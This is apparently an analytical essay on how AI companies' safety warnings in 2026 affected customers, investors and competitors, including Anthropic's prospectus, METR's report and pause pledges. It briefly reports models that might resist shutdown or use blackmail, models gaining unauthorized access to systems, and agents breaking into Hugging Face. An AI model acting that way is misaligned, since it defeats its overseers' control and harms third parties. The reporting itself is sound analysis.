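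A week later, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. After the launch, the US government issued an export control directive ordering the suspension of all access to both models, according to Anthropic. Anthropic later restored them, but its customers had learned that they could suddenly lose access to such a model.

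### Security, marketing or a shortage of computing power

Anthropic says it restricted the model for security reasons, and its conduct in June is the best evidence for that explanation. When the company opened the model to everyone, it still restricted the hacking abilities it had warned about. By Anthropic's account, Fable's classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tests. The company admitted that the classifiers also blocked some harmless requests and would frustrate users. It also required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, which some of them may have disliked. If Anthropic had used the danger only to create scarcity, it would have had little reason to inconvenience paying customers once the scarcity ended.

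The timing is harder to explain. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer "have yet to develop". On June 9, it wrote that its safeguards were robust enough. Perhaps the last test results arrived that week, since Anthropic had been working on the classifiers for months and outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get past them in a bug bounty. Even so, a bank that read the June 2 post would have expected a much longer wait.

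The argument that the warning was marketing rests partly on Anthropic's April announcement, which included benchmark results for general coding and favorable comments from partners. Defenders needed neither to fix anything. The partners' famous names also helped, though they were not wholly independent endorsements. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) lists Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the business partners in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares that November. These companies also had a great deal of software to protect, and might have participated in the same way if they had owned no shares.

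But a company that wants to advertise a product usually wants to sell it too. Anthropic kept its best model off general sale for nine weeks while rivals were catching up. How much it lost by doing so depends on whether the third explanation is true, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

There is some evidence for a shortage of computing power. The high price of Mythos Preview would make sense if the model was expensive to run. In June, Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to restore it "when sufficient capacity allows". It was also buying large amounts of computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes an April agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and several agreements with SpaceX's AI business between May and October. According to Financial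 Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might be unable to serve its customers adequately without enough computing power.

A shortage can explain why Anthropic limited the number of users in April, but not why it chose organizations with critical software or kept blocking hacking requests in June. Security explains those choices better. But if the shortage would have kept the company from serving the general public in April anyway, it lost few sales by withholding the model, and the decision is weaker evidence that it believed its own warning.

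### Sam Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of promoting Mythos with "fear-based marketing". He said on the Core Memory podcast that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify this. He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell a $100 million shelter from it, but only to chosen customers. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also quoted him conceding that some of the safety concerns would be legitimate.

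The comparison shows how a warning can create demand for the warner's own remedy, as in the hospital example, but it fits the prices badly. The $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was the value of credits it was giving away. In June, the company charged the same for Mythos 5, the version without the cyber safeguards, as for Fable 5, so approved defenders paid nothing extra for abilities the public could not have.

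Altman had made frightening statements about AI himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that he wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that in 2023 he signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He may still be right about Anthropic, but his record means that his objection to such statements depends on who makes them or what they are for.

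Within weeks, OpenAI had its own restricted cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Altman said would go only to a select group of trusted defenders. Techzine's *OpenAI prepares GPT-5.5-Cyber for trusted security researchers* reported the announcement and noted that OpenAI had handled GPT-5.4-Cyber similarly. The limited preview opened on May 7. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cited a source who considered the model roughly equal to Mythos, although one major test had put Mythos narrowly ahead.

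OpenAI could point out that it restricted a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, whereas Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview as a whole. That difference mostly disappeared in June, when Anthropic also began selling a guarded model to everyone and an unguarded one to approved users. OpenAI used a similar arrangement for Astra in September. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes as an Astra model for vulnerability research.

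Restricted access began as an exceptional measure and is now a normal part of both companies' product ranges. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three tiers of access, each including its most capable models. Customers must prove who they are and what work they do before they can buy the full product. This is a sensible precaution for a dangerous tool, but it also gives the seller detailed knowledge of its most valuable customers, who may not want to repeat the process with a rival.

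OpenAI has been open about its commercial interest in cybersecurity. On the day OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the company regarded defensive cybersecurity as a vital source of income, and that selling it was one of the top priorities of Dali Rajic, its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said that cybersecurity would be "a big driver of our business", though she gave no forecast.

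Two days after the Critical finding, OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support for organizations that protect essential services. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, the first recipients were to include water utilities, electric grid operators and community banks. Many of these organizations could not afford the tools at full price, so the subsidy may protect people who would otherwise be exposed to cyberattacks. A water utility that builds its security work around OpenAI's tools is also likely to pay for them when the subsidy ends.

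### Did the warnings change demand?

The most direct evidence would be customer sign-ups just before and after a warning, but OpenAI does not appear to have published such figures for Astra or its cyber programs. Some usage figures exist, but they are hard to connect to any announcement. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month working with the company's cyber models. At Fable 5's input price of $10 per million tokens, that many tokens would cost $3 million a month, which is a large bill for a security team but little revenue for a company of OpenAI's size.

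Users like NATO also need warnings less, because they can judge the models by results. The same post describes a review in which software maintainers examined 88 potential flaws found by models from OpenAI and other companies, and confirmed 95 percent of them as genuine. A security team with results like that can decide whether to renew its contract without relying on the developer's warnings, which probably matter most before the first trial.

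Anthropic's revenue is a rougher test. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and Financial Express reported $11.56 billion for the second quarter. That leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, so revenue grew to about 2.4 times that amount in the second quarter, which began six days before the Mythos announcement.

Mythos itself can't have contributed much of this. Only selected organizations could use it, and they started with free credits. Even at full price, their $100 million in credits would have been less than 1 percent of the quarter's revenue. The warning may still have led companies that read about Mythos to buy Opus. But Anthropic had already been growing extremely fast before April, largely because of its programming tool Claude Code, so quarterly totals don't show how much the warning added.

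The third-quarter results fit less well with the idea that the warnings increased sales. In the first full quarter with a Mythos-class model on general sale, revenue grew by 47 percent, to $16.96 billion. That is rapid growth, but much slower than in the previous quarter. If months of warnings had created strong demand, many buyers should have appeared then, although a shortage of computing power could have held sales back.

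Shares in several security companies rose sharply in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business* reported gains since January of about 170 percent for Okta, 130 percent for Fortinet, 121 percent for Palo Alto Networks and 114 percent for CrowdStrike, and said that concern about AI-related security risks had helped attract investors. Zscaler, another security company, gained only about 3.5 percent.

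These figures cover most of a year in which AI agents broke into real companies, so they mix the effects of the warnings and the attacks. Being a Glasswing launch partner does not explain the pattern either, because Okta and Fortinet, which were not on Anthropic's list, rose more than Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, which were. Okta sells tools that control who can log in to company systems, and a Morgan Stanley analyst expected AI agents to help more than double the market for such tools within two years. To isolate a warning's effect, researchers would have to compare each share's movement in the hours after the announcement with the wider market's.

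Rising share prices also do not prove that customers are spending more. The investment firm Wedbush found that companies were shifting their existing security budgets toward broad platforms rather than increasing them. If so, the warnings may have helped large suppliers take business from small ones without changing total spending much.

### The risks in Anthropic's prospectus

Investors face a harder version of the customer's problem because they have to judge models that do not exist yet. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files before first selling shares to the American public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counted 93 pages of risks out of 335. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reported that an earlier version that reached the press had 80 out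 of 261. The discussion of risk therefore grew by 13 pages but fell from 31 to 28 percent of the document.

Some of the risks Anthropic described to investors have few precedents in a share offering. It warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep themselves running. If the company relied on AI to build new AI, hard-to-detect flaws could pass from one model to the next, and new models might arrive too quickly to evaluate properly. Anthropic also listed more conventional risks, including the theft of company data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that the company's dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation were listed too.

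The length of a risk section is weak evidence of danger. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The next longest in that comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't generally considered a threat to humanity. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

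Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company's filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. If so, its lawyers or bankers apparently did not believe that more fear would raise the share price.

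### How securities law treats omission and exaggeration

American law gives a company strong reasons to disclose a risk when it offers shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

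Hiding a danger from investors can cost a company far more than adding another page of warnings. Anthropic's November filing proposed to sell up to $64.4 billion of shares, at no more than $78 each. If the price fell to $50 after investors discovered a danger that the company had hidden, anyone who had paid $78 could claim up to $28 a share. Across the whole offering, that would be about $23 billion, minus any part of the fall that the company could prove had other causes.

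The warning also has to be accurate about what has already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a case against Facebook, which had described the misuse of its users' data as something that could happen when, the investors said, it knew the misuse had already occurred. An AI company would invite the same complaint if its models had broken into other businesses and it wrote only that they "could". Anthropic's filing cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do.

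Exaggerating a product's abilities can be as unlawful as hiding its faults. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share offerings, announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. Investors can sue over statements made outside a registration statement, such as those in blog posts and interviews, under Rule 10b-5, a general rule against securities fraud. They must show that the speaker lied deliberately or was reckless.

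A company that exaggerates a model's danger is less likely to be sued than one that exaggerates its abilities. Investors sue when they have lost money, usually because something turned out worse than the company had told them. Someone who bought shares after reading about a catastrophe that never came has little to complain about. But if investors took the warning as proof of a powerful product and the model turned out to be weak, they could argue that the company had misled them about its abilities, though a "cannot rule out" statement would again be hard to attack.

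Because of this imbalance, companies routinely write long risk sections to protect themselves. SEC rules require them to describe the important risks of owning their shares, and a company that has described a danger is harder to sue when it occurs. In 1995 Congress gave companies some legal protection for their forecasts but excluded initial public offerings, which makes specific warnings more valuable in a filing like Anthropic's. SEC staff reviewing a draft can also ask a company to discuss a risk more fully. National Law Review counted five confidential amendments to Anthropic's filing before the public saw it, though a company may amend a filing for other reasons.

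A risk factor shows that lawyers thought the danger worth mentioning, but gives little idea of how likely the company thinks it is. Numbers, dates and descriptions of past incidents are more informative, because a court can compare them with the company's records.

### The November amendment

In a much more specific addition to the filing, Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it had not reached this conclusion from what it observed in its current models.

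The policy allows this, since an expected doubling in the rate of progress can be enough. To a regulator, the statement that a danger threshold has been crossed means that Anthropic's models may soon improve faster than people can check them. An investor could read the same statement as good news, because it also means that the company's plan is on course. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

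The reference to expectations protects the company in two ways. If Anthropic had said nothing and then accelerated rapidly, investors could have accused it of an omission. If it had announced the threshold without explaining the basis, they might have mistaken a forecast for a measurement. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it proves wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if a company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion, but Anthropic gave its basis in the same sentence.

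### Investors who wanted fewer warnings

Axios reported in August, citing The Information, that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to curb his talk of doom. If warnings simply raised a company's value, its investors would want more of them. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible and that it was unclear who else in the industry would speak so candidly. None of these investors seems to have treated the warnings as a sales technique, though investors who did might not tell a reporter.

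Their worries are understandable, because a company that calls its products dangerous invites regulation, lawsuits and calls for a slowdown. Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the companies' ability to grow. He thought small investors had every reason to doubt that growth.

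Anthropic's valuation also offers little evidence that investors rewarded candor. Before the company began presenting the offering to investors, the press had reported a target of $2 trillion. Observer calculated that the price range in the November 10 amendment implied a valuation of at most about $1.02 trillion. Roughly $85 billion of that was new money, which left about $935 billion for the existing business, slightly less than the $965 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in May. Between May and the amendment, the company had released Fable 5, called for a slowdown and warned of existential risk in its prospectus. It had also disclosed $900.9 billion in spending commitments and reported slower growth, either of which could have lowered the price even without the warnings.

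Safety problems set OpenAI back more visibly. The company filed confidentially for its own share offering in June, but Altman has since signaled that it would not go ahead while safety concerns were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the week of that report, OpenAI also held back a new model that had done poorly in safety evaluations. Both decisions delayed money it could have spent on computing power, while Anthropic was preparing to raise tens of billions of dollars.

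## Competitors: what rivals learn and how they respond

Anthropic also told prospective investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", in a passage quoted by Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the company. Competitors learn from its warnings what an unreleased model can probably do, and they may lose customers who decide to wait for it. They also face questions about why they aren't taking the same precautions, and sometimes receive an offer to slow down together.

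### Learning that something is possible

A rival's announcement can persuade a lab to pursue a capability it had doubted was achievable. Suppose a lab would earn $100 million from an AI system that finds software flaws, but would have to spend $40 million trying to build it. At a 30 percent chance of success, the expected return is $30 million, less than the cost, so the lab doesn't try. If a rival then announces that its unreleased model can find such flaws, the lab might raise its estimate to 60 percent. The expected return becomes $60 million and the lab goes ahead, even though the rival has revealed nothing about how its model works.

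Labs that already have nearly the same capabilities learn much less from a warning than companies further behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber followed Mythos by only a month, probably too soon for OpenAI to have trained a new frontier model in response. Companies further behind may have learned more from Anthropic's warning. But even they could learn little from OpenAI's first Astra post, which included no scores and didn't describe any methods.

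### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Evidence of how a company made progress is far more useful to rivals than news of the progress itself, but the public often needs the same evidence to judge a warning. This conflict became public in November 2026, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with wide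 uncertainty.

The public can read this as a warning that dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than expected, while a rival can take it as advice to use more AI in its own research.

Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop the acceleration. That analysis would have helped the public judge how long the acceleration could last, but it would also have shown rivals where to spend their money.

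Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both of his reasons are plausible, but they justify deleting the same passages, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic removed a particular one to protect the public or to protect its lead.

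Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its access let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and conclude that the public one understated the acceleration.

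Anthropic's policy contains a similar compromise for its risk reports. If a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, the company must show a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer. The reviewer then comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable, so the public gets an expert's opinion without the redacted details being revealed to rivals.

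### Customers who wait for the next model

A company can also hurt a rival by telling customers about a product before releasing it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analyzed this in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). In their model, customers arrive one after another, and each makes a lasting choice between an old technology and an incompatible new one that is not yet on sale. Each customer benefits when others choose the same technology.

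A hypothetical old product has 60 users and gains ten more each month, and a better one goes on sale in four months. If nobody knows about the better product, the old one will have 100 users by the launch, and the new one, starting from zero, may never catch up. If its maker announces it now and all 40 new customers wait for it, it will start with 40 users against the old product's 60. A truthful announcement can therefore decide which product wins. Farrell and Saloner showed that such an announcement can leave customers as a whole worse off, partly because people who already own the old product lose the benefit of new users joining them.

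Later research found such effects in real markets. David Dranove and Neil Gandal's *The DVD-vs.-DIVX Standard War* (2003) found that the announcement of Divx, a competing disc format that soon failed, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao's *Truth or Consequences* (2001) examined "vaporware", software that companies announce long before they deliver it, if they ever do. Its evidence is consistent with some firms deliberately announcing software too early to discourage competitors.

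Farrell and Saloner's assumptions fit AI models only in part.

| Assumption | How well it fits AI models |
|---|---|
| Customers make a lasting choice | Poorly for those who pay by the month or by use; better for those who sign annual contracts or go through identity checks to get restricted access |
| The two products are incompatible | Poorly, since routing services let customers send each task to a different company's model; better for a business that has built its agents around one model |
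| Users gain when others choose the same product | In part: add-ons and trained staff gather around popular tools, but a model's answers don't improve because a neighbor uses it |
| Customers know when the new product will arrive | Not on August 7, when OpenAI gave no date for Astra |
| Anyone who waits can buy it | Not for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not plan to release generally |

Most customers could use Claude in August and switch to Astra in September. Daily Sabah reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models every four to six weeks, so a customer who waited for every promised improvement would never buy anything. Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly in the quarter of the Astra warning. Some large buyers may have delayed signing contracts, but too few to stop that growth.

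A company that announces its next model also risks losing sales of its current one. In *New Product Preannouncing Behavior* (1988), Jehoshua Eliashberg and Thomas Robertson surveyed managers and found that early announcements were more common among firms with less dominant market positions, which have fewer sales to lose. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol when it warned about Astra, so the customers who waited probably included some of its own.

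An AI company that misses a launch date can cite safety, a respectable excuse that software firms accused of vaporware did not have. A warning about a model that never ships could therefore hurt the company's reputation less than vaporware would hurt a software firm's. The Astra and Mythos warnings don't fit this pattern, because a product followed each within weeks.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

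Companies also watch their rivals when deciding how cautious to be. Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell short, whatever other developers did. It withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026, citing a collective action problem. It said that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a post on the newsletter itbb.

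The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic acted on a forecast, and it concedes in its policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it would still strongly consider pausing in some cases. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic commits to safety only when it is ahead. He writes that if competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic plans to match them, but it won't accept a delay if it has made a considerable effort to do so and failed.

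Under the new policy, Anthropic's obligations depend partly on what rivals announce. Its commitment to delay applies when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a model above the automated-research threshold. Such evidence is harder to find when competitors talk about their progress. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans, reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. A few remarks like that could release Anthropic from its commitment.

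By June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both offering to slow development under certain conditions. Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested a multilateral body that could slow development if necessary. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that this looked like "pre-IPO marketing". Neither offer required the company to act until others agreed.

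### The open letter and the August divergence

On July 28, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had more than 1,100 signatures at first, and Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300, from every US frontier AI company, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. Mowshowitz recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and several of his co-founders signed. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

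The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not promise to do so. A promise would have been much harder to agree on. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level is developed in a given jurisdiction. The group suggests that it may be a good idea to start with American rules, before any international agreement.

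Three weeks after the letter, its two main corporate supporters took different positions on pauses. On August 14, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On August 18, OpenAI announced its training pauses. Axios called this a "script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

OpenAI may have been right to pause, and Anthropic may have been right not to. Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", while Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the behavior that might call for a pause. But each company was judging its own safeguards, and Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to other systems during tests, after someone mistakenly connected them to the internet. OpenAI's pause put pressure on Anthropic to explain its decision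 but did not oblige it to pause too. A few days earlier, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* had described the norm as fragile, with no referee.

Employees can apply pressure where regulators don't. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the pause.

### Amodei's essays

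In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

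Sam Altman backed the Anthropic CEO's proposal to slow AI development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company setting a standard and its main rival agreeing to match it. Elon Musk also endorsed the CEO's essay, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. In that case, companies would still compete to develop AI, but the public would see less of their progress.

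Governments were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reported that President Trump replied, "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but noted that Anthropic was winning it. Limiting the pace of progress could protect Anthropic's lead, so rivals had reason to distrust the proposal even if Amodei was sincere.

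In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained on November 30 how he thinks one company can raise standards at others through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the approach works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

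Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy draws others into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He also says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Concern about rivals can therefore weaken a standard even when those rivals have agreed to it.

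### The six-week delay

In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said that the delay would give the company time to improve security and alignment, that no incident had prompted it, and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, except for safety work.

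According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks.

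A delay to one training run can have such a small effect because most other work continues. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its rivals could also keep training. But the delay might reduce risk more than estimated, because Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees.

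Tech Trenches raises the simpler objection that no outsider can confirm the delay because none saw the original schedule. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could in principle confirm it. The company had also disclosed in its October prospectus that it had decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, at a time when a false statement could have brought lawsuits. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, but it also means attentive rivals had known about it for five weeks.

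Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding it, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. It does suggest they weren't very worried about the company falling behind its rivals.

Altman and Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's September call, and Google had then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

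### Competition law and joint pauses

A company can generally pause by itself without breaking competition law. An agreement between rivals to pause is riskier, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. American carmakers settled a 1969 Justice Department lawsuit alleging that they had agreed to hold back pollution-control technology.

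Rivals have more freedom to lobby together for a law that would slow them all, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did something close to this. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. His plan includes an antitrust waiver for agreed limits on the pace of progress, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

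### Do warnings speed up the race?

Warnings could speed up the race if rivals, investors and governments hear about a powerful technology and want it first. Warnings could also make restraint easier, because a lab might be more willing to stop if it believes the danger is real and knows that its rivals believe it too.

The same warning could lead a lab to pause or leave it racing, depending on what the lab expects its rival to do. Suppose each of two labs gains 1 more from racing than from pausing if its rival pauses, and 2 more if its rival races. Both will race. A warning then convinces each lab that racing would bring it an extra 1.5 in expected harm. A lab that trusts its rival to pause now does better by pausing, since 1 − 1.5 is negative. But a lab that expects its rival to race will still race, since 2 − 1.5 is positive. If the warning also makes winning look more valuable and adds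 1 to each gain, racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does.

The New Indian Express describes a more complete model, from a preprint by the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that includes the gap between the two competitors. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. That outcome ends if the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. If Chinese developers believed a warning, it might therefore achieve more than export controls, but the Global Times's reaction suggests that an American company would find it hard to persuade them.

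There is little direct evidence that warnings have made anyone speed up. Trump's reply shows that a call for caution can prompt a politician to talk about winning, and Google's releases show that a company can support a slowdown and keep shipping. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back, citing Boeing's concealment of the 737 Max's limitations as it tried to catch up with Airbus. But competition would have pushed AI companies forward even without warnings. METR attributes Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing more of the research, which could also have happened without warnings.

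The evidence for restraint is more concrete but modest. Rivals endorsed the same letter and adopted the same kind of evaluators, and both leading labs delayed some training. However, the Hugging Face break-in contributed to OpenAI's pauses and to Amodei's change of mind. Holding back can also shrink a company's lead. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding Mythos from February to June.

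## Public reputation: trust, attention and blame

A company that withholds a model may lose part of its lead, but it can also look responsible. Warnings about future dangers may draw public attention away from harms that AI is already causing. A company that has warned of a danger may also attract less blame when something goes wrong, because it can say that it saw the problem coming or that the whole industry shares it. A warning can also bring a company a lot of attention without much trust, as OpenAI found in 2019.

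### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model was trained on 8 million web pages and could continue a passage coherently for a page or more. OpenAI said it would withhold the full model, its dataset and its training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It also acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work, which meant that withholding it could at most give others time to prepare.

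OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The sizes below are in parameters, or weights.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

The digital rights group EFF agreed that cheap, convincing fake text deserved a debate, but criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. VentureBeat noted that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results. Others accused OpenAI of seeking hype. A former OpenAI intern discussed that charge in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but also described being shocked by the quality of GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. About two years earlier, the former intern had searched a dialogue system's output for a single plausible sentence.

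The press made the warning stronger. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase that OpenAI had not used in its announcement. The magazine also ran *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision on the grounds that researchers have to consider how people will misuse what they publish.

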